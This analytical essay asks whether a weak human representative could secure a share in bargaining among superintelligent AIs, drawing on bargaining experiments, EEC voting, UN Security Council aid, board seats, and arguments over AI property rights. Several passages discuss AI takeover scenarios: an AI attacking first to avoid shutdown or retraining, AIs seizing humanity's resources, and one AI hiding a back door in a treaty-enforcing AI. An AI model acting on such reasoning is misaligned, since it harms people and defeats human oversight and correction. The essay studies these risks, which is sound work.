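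Each player saw the other two labeled as human or AI but didn't know their own label. All three players were human. The researchers assigned the labels by a fixed rotation, so there was no reason for the players labeled as AIs to differ from the others in skill, personality or strategy.

In groups with both labels, players labeled as AIs earned 72.5 pence per round, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by players labeled as human. They were part of the final agreement in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for players labeled as human. When included, they earned an average of 87.3 pence, compared with 99.6 pence. The researchers estimate that these worse terms accounted for 71 percent of the earnings gap and exclusion for 29 percent.

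In an earlier experiment by Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues with the same bargaining structure, women also earned less than men, but mostly because others left them out of agreements. Counting how often a party gets into the final agreement would therefore capture most of these women's disadvantage but miss most of the disadvantage described above.

Players made worse offers to supposed AIs from the start. When a player faced one opponent of each kind, the first proposal of a round offered the "human" about 3.3 points and the "AI" about 2.5. The payoff gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

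It also made no clear difference whom the supposed AI was working for. Half the groups heard that some players might be AI agents, and the other half heard that some might be humans who had delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16.0 pence in the first case and 14.8 in the second, although the data don't rule out a small benefit from representing a human.

The "AI" label lowered a player's earnings mainly when the other players had someone they preferred to deal with. A single "AI" grouped with two "humans" earned 65.9 pence, a quarter less than the others in its group, but groups of three "AIs" earned almost as much as groups of three "humans", 76.8 pence against 80.5. Being different from the other two players does not explain the loss, since a single "human" grouped with two "AIs" earned 87.3 pence, more than either of them.

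The label explains the gap, but the study does not show why people reacted to it. They may have thought an AI deserved less or expected it to settle for less. Dropout is another source of uncertainty, because nearly a third of the roughly 3,200 people who joined a group were missing from the final analysis, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether players' dropout rates differed by label.

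The second explanation would matter more for H. Even superintelligences with no prejudice about whom they deal with would have expectations. In Shaked's three-player example, a player with a full veto could end up with nothing just because everyone expected it to. H could correct a false expectation by showing the AIs that it refuses bad offers. The supposed AIs in the experiment could communicate only through their moves in the game and didn't know they had been labeled.

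The disfavored players' overall results are more hopeful. They averaged 3.5 of the 12 points, when an equal share would have been 4. Two players could always have split everything and left out the third, but 58 percent of agreements included all three.

Fairness probably explains some of this, but proposers also have a selfish reason to include someone they don't need. In committee experiments described by Van Damme and colleagues, where delay was expensive, proposers often offered something to more members than necessary, as insurance in case one refused. The players that Godazgar and colleagues studied also lost money by waiting. In that study, 13 percent of initial pairings between two "humans" and 18 percent of those between two "AIs" broke up before the ten seconds had passed. A third player who was still backing the same division could save the deal.

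H could sell this kind of insurance to AIs that were unsure of each other. It would be worth little to the AIs in most of the earlier examples, because they can check in advance whether a partner will sign.

The three-player agreements also show that a party can consent to a deal and still do badly out of it. In mixed groups, supposed AIs earned about 12 pence less than supposed humans even when everybody agreed. They had little choice, since the other two could make a deal without them and leave them with zero. H's signature on a treaty among superintelligences would therefore not be enough to show that H had received a good share, because H might have accepted a bad one to avoid getting nothing.

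### Whether warmth or skill can make up for weakness

H is cooperative and highly capable, so it matters whether either quality gets a weak bargainer more. Godazgar and colleagues build on several experiments relevant to cooperativeness. Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that people are keen to exploit a benevolent AI. Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. Language-model agents overcame this penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

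This fits the argument about the rock with "cooperate" written on it. Even people, who feel sorry for the helpless, seem to take advantage of a generous partner when it is a machine. Acting fairly works better than acting generously, perhaps because a fair partner can withhold rewards as well as give them.

Trustworthiness can also win a player a seat in the first place. Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that people who could choose their partners learned to prefer trustworthy AIs to humans. They had to learn this from experience, whereas superintelligences might be able to look inside their partners.

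The evidence on skill comes mostly from players who already have the stronger role. Van Damme and colleagues describe ultimatum games in two Chinese villages. In a matrilineal Mosuo village, where women decide how to divide resources in large extended families, female proposers demanded less than male ones and earned more than anyone else. In a patriarchal Yi village, female proposers demanded more than the men and earned the least. The Mosuo women seem to have been better at judging what the other side would accept. Their skill helped them make the most of the proposer's role, which was the same for everyone.

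A party with a veto can also fail to use it. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, responders accepted almost any offer because they thought they had been unlucky to get the responder's role, not that the proposer had insulted them. The average offer there was 26 percent and the most common was 15 percent, while American players in the same study offered over 40 percent on average. The rules gave both groups of responders the same power, so a representative with a veto would also need the skill or stubbornness to use it.

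None of these experiments varies a bargainer's skill while holding its fallback fixed, but they are consistent with Mohseni's model, in which better negotiators helped humans only while the AI had some reason to deal with them. Y gained a great deal from seeing what it was voting on, because it had a veto. Z would have received the same 10 points however well it negotiated, because the rules gave it no bargaining power.

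### How much depends on human norms

Players in a laboratory who share with someone powerless might do so because they care about that person, follow a habit, or fear what someone else will do. Superintelligences could have that fear without the care or the habit.

The simplest test is the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides the money and the other has no say. Kagel and Wolfe note that more than half the dictators in one such experiment gave something away when dividing $5 or $10, though much less than people offer in ultimatum games. Other researchers found that giving fell sharply when they added one choice that most people would not normally take, so some of the generosity depends on how the experimenter sets up the decision.

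In their section of the 2014 retrospective, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels describe fairness as mostly self-centered. People will give up quite a lot of money to get a fair deal for themselves, but only a little to get one for somebody else. Fairness has almost no influence in competitive markets, though people may care about it as much there as in the ultimatum game. Bolton and Ockenfels think this is because a responder in the ultimatum game can force a fair outcome by refusing, whereas a trader who holds out for an equal split loses the sale to someone less concerned with fairness.

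Habits of fairness can also last long after they stop being profitable. The retrospective includes a computer simulation of two large populations playing an ultimatum game over $40, in which higher-earning strategies gradually become more common. At the start, proposers usually offer about $33 and keep $7. Hardly anything changes for about 6,000 rounds. Then, within a few hundred rounds, proposers switch to offering $10 and keeping $30.

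Most experiments with people last about ten rounds, so they mainly measure the habits players arrive with. A superintelligence could find out that it could keep more by running the simulation itself before the talks began, instead of playing 6,000 rounds.

The simulated responders still end up with a quarter of the money, although they have no feelings about fairness. Enough of them would refuse less than $10 to make lower offers unprofitable, so nobody makes those offers any more, and the responders who would refuse them lose nothing. This is the most encouraging result here for a representative with a real veto, because a convention of refusing low offers can survive among players who care only about money. Such a convention would not help a player like Z, whose refusal costs the others nothing.

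## Measured value of real seats: Luxembourg, the Security Council and company boards

The players in these experiments played for about an hour with a few dollars at stake. Governments and companies have much more at stake, and have had decades to learn what the weakest members of their councils and boards can do. Researchers have measured the value of three kinds of seat: Luxembourg's in the early European Economic Community, those of the rotating members of the UN Security Council, and those of employees on company boards.

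### Luxembourg's vote

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members. Their governments made decisions in a Council of Ministers, many of which needed 12 of the 17 votes. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Luxembourg's share looked generous, because it had one vote for about 310,000 people while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million.

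Luxembourg's one vote could never change the result under this rule. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so its vote could matter only if the other countries in favor had exactly 11. That was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. The rule lasted until new members joined in 1973.

The Shapley–Shubik index applies the Shapley value to voting. A member's index is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which that member is pivotal, meaning its votes bring the coalition up to the winning threshold. Under the 12-vote rule, each large country is pivotal in 14 of every 60 orders, Belgium and the Netherlands in 9 each, and Luxembourg in none.

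*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) argues that this textbook example is misleading, partly because the Council also used other rules. When the treaty did not require a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, a decision needed the support of four countries as well as 12 votes. Luxembourg's vote could then matter only when the three large countries, which had 12 votes between them, needed a fourth country, and this gives it an index of 1 in 60. Some decisions, such as exceptions to the treaty, had to be unanimous, which gave all six countries the same power.

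| Voting rule | Each large country | Belgium and the Netherlands, each | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 17 votes | 23.3% | 15% | 0% |
| 12 votes and four countries | 21.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Unanimity | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 12 of 17 votes, with three small countries voting together | 23.3% | 10% | 10% |

The last row assumes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg choose a position by majority and then cast their five votes as a bloc. If Belgium and Luxembourg support a proposal, the Netherlands has to vote for it too. Luxembourg therefore controls all five votes whenever the other two disagree.

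The bloc has 30 percent of the power, the same share that Belgium and the Netherlands have between them when the three countries vote separately. Luxembourg's 10 percent therefore comes entirely from its two neighbors, which give up 5 points each. Both had unusually close relations with Luxembourg. Belgium and Luxembourg had shared an economic union since 1922, and all three countries had agreed on a customs union in 1944. H could get a vote that mattered in the same way, but only if two of the AIs let it break ties between them when they could just as well bargain with each other.

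### What Luxembourg obtained

The 12-vote rule mattered less in practice than on paper. Every country had a veto until the end of 1965. By then France was boycotting the Council in a dispute over farm prices, the Community's budget and British membership. The crisis ended in January 1966 with an agreement that whenever a decision threatened a country's vital interests, the members would keep negotiating until everyone could accept the result. This gave each country an informal veto weeks after the formal one had lapsed.

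Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the meetings and proposed the compromise. He was on good terms with the other governments and had kept them talking during France's boycott. But they needed a compromise to bring France back, and they would hardly have rewritten the rules to bring back Luxembourg. Luxembourg got the same veto as France because the agreement covered every member. This is an encouraging precedent for humanity, since a strong AI might also insist on a veto for its own protection. But the other AIs would have to extend that veto to humanity, and they might prefer to limit it to members whose departure would hurt them.

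Luxembourg also obtained more than a country of its size could normally expect. In 1965 the six governments agreed to merge the executives of their three European organizations, which meant Luxembourg would lose the coal and steel authority it had hosted since 1952. They gave it the European Investment Bank as compensation, and it kept the Court of Justice and the secretariat of the European Parliament. Luxembourg could have blocked the merger, because all six countries had to ratify the treaty. Three of its prime ministers later became president of the European Commission.

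It is hard to tell how much of this came from the veto and how much from Luxembourg being a neighbor that nobody feared. The two probably reinforced each other. But the one clearly identifiable concession to Luxembourg, the bank, was part of a deal that needed its consent.

A seat can also include the right to make proposals, which may be worth something even if the holder's vote isn't. Suppose any two of A, B and C can divide the 100 units, and H's vote counts for nothing. One of the four is drawn at random to make a proposal. If the proposal fails, they draw again, losing almost nothing by the delay. An AI making a proposal needs one other AI to agree, and H needs two. Each AI expects 30 units on average from the talks, so it accepts an offer of 30. When H is drawn, it offers 30 each to two of the AIs and keeps 40. H is drawn a quarter of the time, so its seat is worth 10 units on average.

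This works only because H can choose which two AIs to deal with. If all three AIs had to agree, each would hold out for a third of the total, and nothing would be left for H. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* uses models of this kind to argue that Luxembourg had some power as a proposer of compromises. But under the 12-vote rule, the Commission made the formal proposals, so any such power must have been informal. The AIs could likewise let H attend and vote but allow only themselves to make proposals.

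### Votes on the Security Council

The UN Security Council can authorize sanctions and military action. Five of its 15 members are permanent and can each veto a resolution: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other ten serve for two years and have no veto. A resolution needs nine votes in favor.

By the Shapley–Shubik index, these temporary members have almost no power. A temporary member is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three other temporary members have joined before it, which happens in about one in 540 of the possible joining orders. Its index is less than 0.2 percent, compared with 19.6 percent for a permanent member.

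Yet countries campaign hard for these seats, and the seats seem to bring in money. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid developing countries received during their terms with what they received at other times, adjusting for differences across years and regions. It uses US aid figures from 1946 to 2001 and UN figures starting in 1960. On average, a temporary member received 59 percent more aid from the United States and 8 percent more from the UN. The UN increase is too small to distinguish from chance, and the US increase only just meets a lenient standard of statistical significance.

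The timing is more persuasive than the averages:

| | Change in US aid | Change in UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year of term | +55% | +10% |
| Second year of term | +104% | +19% |
| First year after term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after term | +16% | +4% |

US and UN aid both peak in the second year of the term. The increases after the term are statistically indistinguishable from zero. UN aid falls more slowly, probably because it is recorded when it is paid out, while US aid is recorded when it is promised.

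Extra aid could have two innocent explanations. A seat might draw attention to a country's needs, or a country that was becoming more prominent might win both a seat and more aid. In either case, the aid should not fall as soon as the term ends. A country cannot serve two terms in a row, so it must leave on a fixed date, however prominent it has become.

The aid also depended on how much the council had to do. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council. Temporary members got essentially no extra US aid in the quietest third of years and about 170 percent more in the busiest third. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they could not have timed their terms to match a crisis. A typical developing country received an extra $16 million a year from the United States while on the council, and an extra $45 million in the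 busiest years.

The 170 percent figure depends heavily on countries that received no aid in some years. Without those years, the increase in the busiest years drops to about 40 percent. The pattern across quiet and busy years remains, so the evidence that the votes had a price is stronger than the evidence for its size.

The pattern of UN aid also suggests that the United States was the buyer. Among the five largest UN aid agencies, only the children's fund, UNICEF, gave temporary members clearly more in busy years, an increase of 63 percent. The United States has long had more influence over UNICEF than over the other four, and every UNICEF director since 1947 had been American.

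### Why anyone would pay for so little power

The index averages over every possible order because it is calculated as if nobody knows how the members will vote. A government trying to pass a resolution knows a good deal about how they will vote. Once it has the permanent members on its side, it needs four more votes, which can come only from the ten elected members. If three of those have agreed and only one is still undecided, that country can block the resolution, whatever its index.

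The vote is then something to trade, like labor or oil. The buyer wants it, cannot make it, and will lose something if the owner withholds it. H's vote would be like this if rival AIs needed it to form a majority.

A temporary member's main problem is that other members are also selling their votes. If two undecided countries could each supply the last vote, the buyer can play them against each other. Seven of the ten temporary members would have to refuse together to block a resolution that all the permanent members support. This may be why the payments were so modest, with even $45 million being tiny next to the cost of a war.

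A seat can also expose a weak party to pressure that it would have avoided by staying away. Yemen voted against authorizing force before the Gulf War of 1991, and the United States cut its aid to the country. The resolution passed anyway, so Yemen lost a lot over a vote that did the United States very little harm.

The later paper *Buying Votes and International Organizations* examines who gets the benefits, using voting records from 1960 to 2015. It finds that the United States favors its allies when it gives aid directly. It argues that major powers reward less popular governments through international organizations such as the International Monetary Fund, where voters at home are less likely to notice. These rewards are often loans that the country must repay, and they go to governments. Aid given for strategic reasons may do little for the poor. We have assumed that H is loyal, so it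 would at least not sell humanity's vote for its own benefit.

None of these studies can show what a country would have done without the money. Kuziemko and Werker point out that most resolutions pass unanimously, because governments rarely put one to a vote unless they expect to win. Some of the aid could have gone to countries that would have agreed anyway. But a government would have reason to pay more in the years when votes matter most only if it thought the votes were worth having.

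### Employees on German company boards

Large German companies have an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and monitors the executives and approves major decisions. From 1952, stock corporations generally had to let their employees elect a third of the supervisory board. In 1994, the German parliament abolished this requirement for corporations with up to 500 employees that were founded on or after August 10 of that year. Older corporations had to keep their employee representatives.

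This last-minute compromise created something close to an experiment. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. They also compared limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, from the same two periods, because older firms might pay differently for other reasons. If employee representation raises pay, the pay gap between older and newer firms should be larger among the corporations.

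The law did change who sat on the boards. Among small listed corporations, employees held 30 percent of the seats in those founded before 1994 and 3 percent in those founded afterward. Founders don't seem to have cared much about the change, since they neither rushed to start corporations just after the cutoff nor shifted away from limited liability companies.

Employees on the board had no detectable effect on pay. After allowing for differences in who worked at each firm, pay was an estimated 0.4 to 2.3 percent higher at firms with employee representatives, but none of these estimates was clearly different from zero. The main comparison rules out an increase of more than 4 percent, whereas union members in the United States are typically estimated to earn 10 to 20 percent more. Pay was no more equal within the firms, and workers' share of what the firms produced did not rise.

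Firms with employee representatives had between 55 and 80 percent more capital per worker than firms without them. These estimates are very imprecise, so the safest conclusion is that representation did not reduce investment. If shareholders had responded by investing less, workers might have gained bargaining power without getting higher wages. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted such a response in 1979. They expected employees with a say in running a firm to start "eating it up" and investors to keep their money away.

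Jäger and colleagues also tested bargaining power directly, by measuring how much workers gain when their firm does well. In firms without employee representatives, 10 percent more output per worker went with about 0.7 percent higher pay. The figure was almost the same in firms with representatives. Even if a seat on the board made a firm 7.5 percent more productive, the study's highest main estimate, workers could expect only about half a percent more pay.

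### More seats, and other countries

An obvious explanation is that shareholders held two thirds of the seats and could always outvote the employees. Another is that supervisory boards don't set wages directly, and employee representatives have a legal duty to act in the company's interest. In much of Germany, unions and employers' associations also negotiate minimum pay for whole industries, which may leave individual firms less room to raise it. This is probably not the main reason, because Jäger and colleagues found no larger effect in industries where these agreements covered fewer firms.

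Evidence from larger firms helps separate the effect of having more seats from the effect of being able to block decisions. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must give employees half the board seats, but the chair, who normally represents shareholders, can break a tie. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid which found that raising the employees' share of seats from a third to a half made no significant difference to average wages. In the coal and steel industries, a 1951 law gave employees full parity. Jäger and colleagues cite an estimate by Jan Svejnar that this raised wages by 6 percent. That estimate compares averages for whole industries, so something else could explain the increase, but it fits the idea that extra seats start to matter when the other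 side can no longer win every vote.

Blandhol and colleagues studied Norway, where companies have a single board that is closer to the daily running of the business. Workers who moved to a firm with employee representatives gained about 4 percent in pay compared with colleagues who moved to a firm without them. Those who moved in the other direction lost about 3 percent. When a firm's output fell by 10 percent, wages fell by 0.2 percent in firms with representatives and 0.9 percent in firms without.

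Firms with worker representatives are also larger and more unionized, and once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for both, the advantage disappeared. They also used a Norwegian rule that lets employees demand a representative once a firm has 30 workers, and found no jump in average wages at that size. This test is rather weak, because the share of workers with a representative rose only from about 8 to 16 percent. Even if representation raised pay by 10 percent, average wages would have risen by less than 1 percent. But firms that introduced representation during the study also saw little change in pay compared with firms that did so later.

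The same problem could mislead someone watching a treaty among superintelligences. If the parties with seats do better than those without, that may be because parties with something to offer are more likely to get seats.

Finland is a partial exception. In 1991 it gave employees in firms with at least 150 workers a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compares these firms with smaller ones before and after the change. Output per worker rose, and the firms with representation dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed. Workers were no less likely to quit, which suggests that their jobs had not become much more attractive. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a summary of this research, describes the effect on Finnish wages as small but positive.

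### Information and trust

Jäger and Schoefer think the Finnish results come from better communication. Finnish firms and their workers negotiate the form of representation, and they usually choose something closer to sharing information than to sharing control. Managers can learn from workers about problems they would otherwise miss. Workers who have seen the accounts may be more willing to believe that a firm is in trouble and to look for savings other than dismissals.

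Some evidence from Germany supports this view. Supervisory boards reportedly make most decisions unanimously, and employee representatives often describe their aim as protecting the company through long-term investment. If each side trusts the other to stay, shareholders have less reason to hold back money for fear that workers will later demand a larger share of the proceeds.

But none of these studies measured trust. The higher investment in Germany could also mean that managers and employees worked together to expand the company with money that shareholders would have preferred as dividends. The benefits of a seat may be small because many European workplaces already consult their workers informally, as Jäger and Schoefer note. A formal seat might do more where the two sides hardly talk.

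If this reading is right, a seat can help a weak party in two ways that don't require a veto. It can win concessions that the others lose little by granting, such as a warning before a decision or a less harmful way of carrying it out. It can also make the total larger, though the weak party may receive very little of the increase. H might persuade the AIs to route a project around an inhabited star system if the detour required few extra resources and they had not thought of it.

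Superintelligences would have less to learn from H than managers have to learn from their workers, because they could study humans directly. They would also need a reason to accept even a small concession. A company gains from avoiding harm to its workers because it wants them to stay and work well, but an AI that doesn't need humans would gain nothing from avoiding harm to them.

### What the others lose when one member refuses

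These seats differ in size, formality and prestige, but one comparison accounts for most of the differences in what their holders received:

| Seat | What the others lose if its holder refuses | What the holder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg under the 12-vote rule | Nothing | No voting power |
| Luxembourg when all six must agree | The whole decision | An equal share of voting power; the investment bank after the 1965 merger |
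| Temporary Security Council member in a quiet year | Very little | No clear increase in aid |
| Temporary member in a busy year | A vote they may need, but can often get elsewhere | More aid, for about as long as the term |
| Employees with a third of a German board | No votes they need, though perhaps some cooperation | No detectable increase in pay |

The test has to apply to each decision separately. Luxembourg's seat was worthless or powerful depending on which article of the treaty the Council was using, and a Security Council vote became valuable when a crisis began. H might have no influence over how the AIs divide distant galaxies but a great deal over a matter that needs human consent, if there is one. It would do well to link the two by withholding its consent on the second until it gets something on the first, as Luxembourg did with the merger treaty.

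Refusing to vote is also different from refusing to cooperate. Employees on a German board can't defeat a proposal, but the workforce can strike, quit or work badly. The board members' influence may partly come from what those workers could do. H would have no similar leverage if the AIs didn't need human labor.

Security Council votes also confer legitimacy, which H's vote might not. Governments often want a resolution because other governments and their own voters will see a war as more legitimate if the UN has approved it. H's approval would have this value only if some powerful party cared whether humanity had agreed. Otherwise, the AIs would have no reason to offer anything for it unless their own rules required H's approval.

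### Who enforces the rules

A seat has these effects only if the others accept that the rules bind them. If a company wants to keep operating in Germany, its shareholders can't dismiss the employee representatives, because the law requires those seats and the courts enforce it. Some shareholders of older corporations argued that the 1994 cutoff date was arbitrary and violated the constitutional principle of equality. The courts upheld the date, and Germany's highest court did so as recently as 2014.

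The European Community had a treaty and a court, but no police who could make France attend meetings. When France stayed away, the other members changed how they applied the rules. Luxembourg could rely on the treaty mostly because its larger neighbors wanted the Community to survive.

The Security Council is even less able to bind powerful countries. In 2003, the United States sought a resolution authorizing the invasion of Iraq, and temporary members were reportedly offered large rewards for their support. The United States could not get enough votes, so it invaded without putting the resolution to a vote. A powerful country has no reason to offer more for a vote on the council than it would lose by acting without the council.

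Superintelligences dividing the universe would resemble the Security Council more than a German company, because no outside court would be strong enough to overrule them. They might build an enforcer by giving a new AI control of their weapons and binding it to uphold the treaty. H's seat could then be as secure as an employee's seat on a German company's board, even if humanity had no power of its own. But the AIs would write the enforcer's instructions before it existed, so H would first need to give them a reason to include its seat.

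## Property and votes held by people who cannot defend them

The AIs might have their own reason to build an enforcer that protects H. They may need property law among themselves, and the simplest version would cover everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer law to values* (2009), which compares living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell, so whether the locals steal matters far more than whether they value those skills. If the robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on what they own, whatever the robots' goals.

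*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response to Hanson, adds that rules are easier to check than values. Checking whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks is already hard, and checking whether its policy on breaks is the best by everybody's standards is almost impossible. The response makes an exception for a single AI that quickly takes control of everything, because its values would then matter most.

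A property law raises the owner's disagreement point. If H owns 5 of the 100 units and the law holds, H has 5 units whether or not it reaches an agreement. If H owns 5 percent of the businesses that use the units, and their profits grow tenfold, its income from them grows tenfold.

But a property law protects only what people already own, and nobody owns the distant galaxies. H would get some of them only if it held shares in whatever reached them first, or if the law gave everyone a claim to unowned things.

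### Why a strong owner might protect a weak one

Hanson doesn't explain why the robots would apply their law to humans. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, offers a reason in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which is about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because seizing it would make every other owner wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing, so even owners whose property was never seized would find less to buy.

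Assadi's main historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops. In a 2026 podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole decline.

The same reasoning applies to the 100 units. Suppose H owns 5 and A, B and C own about 31.7 each. If the AIs take H's units and share them equally, each will have 33.3. But if the seizure creates more than a 5 percent chance that an AI will later lose everything, that AI will have less, on average, than the 31.7 it started with. The risk needed to deter the AIs equals H's share of the total. If H owned only 1 unit, a 1 percent risk would be enough, so a small holding is safer than a large one.

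Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, doubts that the AIs would see any such risk. They could take the property of those who contribute nothing and leave everyone else alone, so an AI that still did useful work would have no reason to worry.

Assadi replies that the AIs will probably differ a lot in ability. The weakest may do useful work now, but better AIs will eventually replace them, leaving them to live on their savings like the humans. This gives them a reason to object to a rule that lets others rob the obsolete. Filan suggests that AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asks why humans couldn't upgrade too, for example by running as digital copies of their brains.

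Unlike Mohseni's model, this gives selfish AIs a reason to protect people they don't need. Like the reputation effect, it depends on the AIs being insecure. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, similarly expects an AI to uphold a shared framework if it is a small player among many others with different goals, a condition that three AIs each owning nearly a third of everything would not meet.

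### Contracts with AIs that still need people

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. They argue that under current law, humans and a capable AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. The company that owns the AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, so the AI's best option is to attack first.

A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, such as an agreement to trade computing power for a cancer cure. Each trade makes both sides a little richer, and the prospect of many more can make peace worth more than victory. AIs would need the right to own what they earn and to sue anyone who damages it.

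Humans must have something to sell for this to work. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She does better to pay an accountant $300 than to give up $500 of work. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, because people don't use up chips. But an AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve than to pay them, because people need energy too.

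The argument does not apply to the most capable AIs, like those H is dealing with, which could overpower humanity with little loss to themselves and have no use for human work. Salib and Goldstein write that "[w]e are dead either way," whether or not people grant these AIs rights.

They also accept that rights could help a weaker AI become one of these, since it could spend its earnings on research or weapons. They would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would punish each violation according to how much it helped an AI escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm.

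Salib and Goldstein offer some evidence that property can be safe without votes. Noncitizens in the United States can't vote in federal elections, and foreign companies can't vote at all, yet American courts enforce their contracts. Such groups are protected partly because they are useful. Few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them.

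Assadi's proposal relies on AIs joining the human economy while people still have work to offer. The AIs would build up savings under human law, so even after they no longer needed people, replacing that law would put their own savings at risk.

### A rule that leaves humans out

All of this fails if the AIs can protect themselves with a rule that covers only AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they can. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will rob his neighbors. Likewise, an AI could take what it liked from humans and still be reliable toward other AIs.

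They also imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The human residents would predictably take over, though it is hard to say when or how.

People often settle for a simple rule that covers everyone because they can't agree on the exceptions. AIs that are better at judging complicated rules would need that compromise less. Humans already apply different rules to animals without much difficulty. Someone who would never steal a neighbor's cat may have their own cat spayed, and hardly anyone worries about what this implies for people.

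Assadi accepts that the argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another rule. A single dominant AI wouldn't need a general rule, and neither would AIs that could coordinate perfectly. But Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate that well, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for other AIs. If several AIs built a new one to enforce a treaty, one of them could hide a back door in it.

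Assadi also points out that large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to robbery. Amazon is vastly better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't rob them. The clearest exception Assadi knows of is Tasmania, where British settlers killed most of the Aboriginal people in the nineteenth century and removed the survivors. The two groups shared no legal system. Assadi therefore expects the greatest danger if a powerful society of AIs meets humanity suddenly, and much less if many kinds of AI join human organizations gradually.

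The ice cream seller is a weak comparison, though, because police and courts protect the seller from Amazon. And if the AIs can read each other's code, as we have assumed, they can check whether an AI that robs humans would rob them next.

The weakest AIs might still fear becoming obsolete, but a rule could reassure them without covering humans. It could protect every AI that was useful when the treaty began, along with its savings, for as long as the AI existed, even if it became obsolete. Louisiana adopted a voting rule of roughly this kind, known as a grandfather clause, in 1898.

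### Black voters in the American South

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish between legal political power, which comes from constitutions and election laws, and actual power, which comes from money, weapons and the ability to organize. A group that loses legal power can still use its actual power to get its way. One of their examples is the South after the Civil War.

In 1867, about two thirds of Black men of voting age in Mississippi registered to vote under army supervision. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870. But during the 1870s the federal government stopped protecting Black voters, and white Democrats took over the Southern states through violence and fraud. In 1890 Mississippi adopted a poll tax and a literacy test that officials could apply as they liked. By 1892, fewer than 6 percent of Black men there were registered.

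Louisiana required voters to be able to read or to own property. This would have excluded many poor white men, so the state exempted men who could vote at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. Almost no Black man in Louisiana could vote then. The rule never mentioned race, but the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1897 to 5,320 in 1900.

White registration fell too, from about 164,000 to 125,000, because the exemption was open for only a few months and a poll tax kept many poor men away. Poor white men therefore had good reason to fear that they would be next, as Assadi's argument predicts. But their fear neither prevented nor reversed the exclusion of Black voters. A group may still set a precedent that endangers its own weaker members.

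Landowners depended on Black Southerners' labor throughout this period, but they wanted that labor without letting the workers vote, and they had enough power to get their way. Being needed protects people's rights only if they can withhold what others need. Laws against leaving a job and the threat of violence made withholding labor very difficult.

In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused to order Alabama to register Jackson Giles and thousands of other Black men to vote. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat" white Alabamians if they were determined to keep Black people from voting.

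Property did better than votes for a while, which gives Hanson some support. Black farmers owned around 15 million acres by 1910, most of it bought while they were losing the vote. Their white neighbors relied on the same land titles and contracts. But Black farmers lost roughly 90 percent of this land over the rest of the century. Some sold it and moved to cities, while others lost it through fraud, forced sales, discrimination in government lending, or violence. Owners without votes could do little about officials who treated them unfairly.

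Just before the Voting Rights Act of 1965, about 7 percent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. The Act allowed the federal government to send its own officials to register voters, and by 1967 the figure was about 60 percent. The constitutional right was already 95 years old when the Act passed. The main change was that the federal government, which was stronger than the state, was now enforcing it.

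The federal government had reasons to act by then. Protesters had made segregation costly and embarrassing, and millions of Black Americans had moved to northern cities where they could vote. H would have no equivalent source of pressure if no humans elsewhere had power either.

Mohseni makes a similar point about laws meant to protect humans who have lost all leverage. Either another AI would enforce such a law, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about humans, or the law would have to be a constraint inside the AIs, which is a form of alignment. Assadi would presumably answer that the AIs would enforce the law for their own benefit, but that returns to the question of whether they would include humans in its protection.

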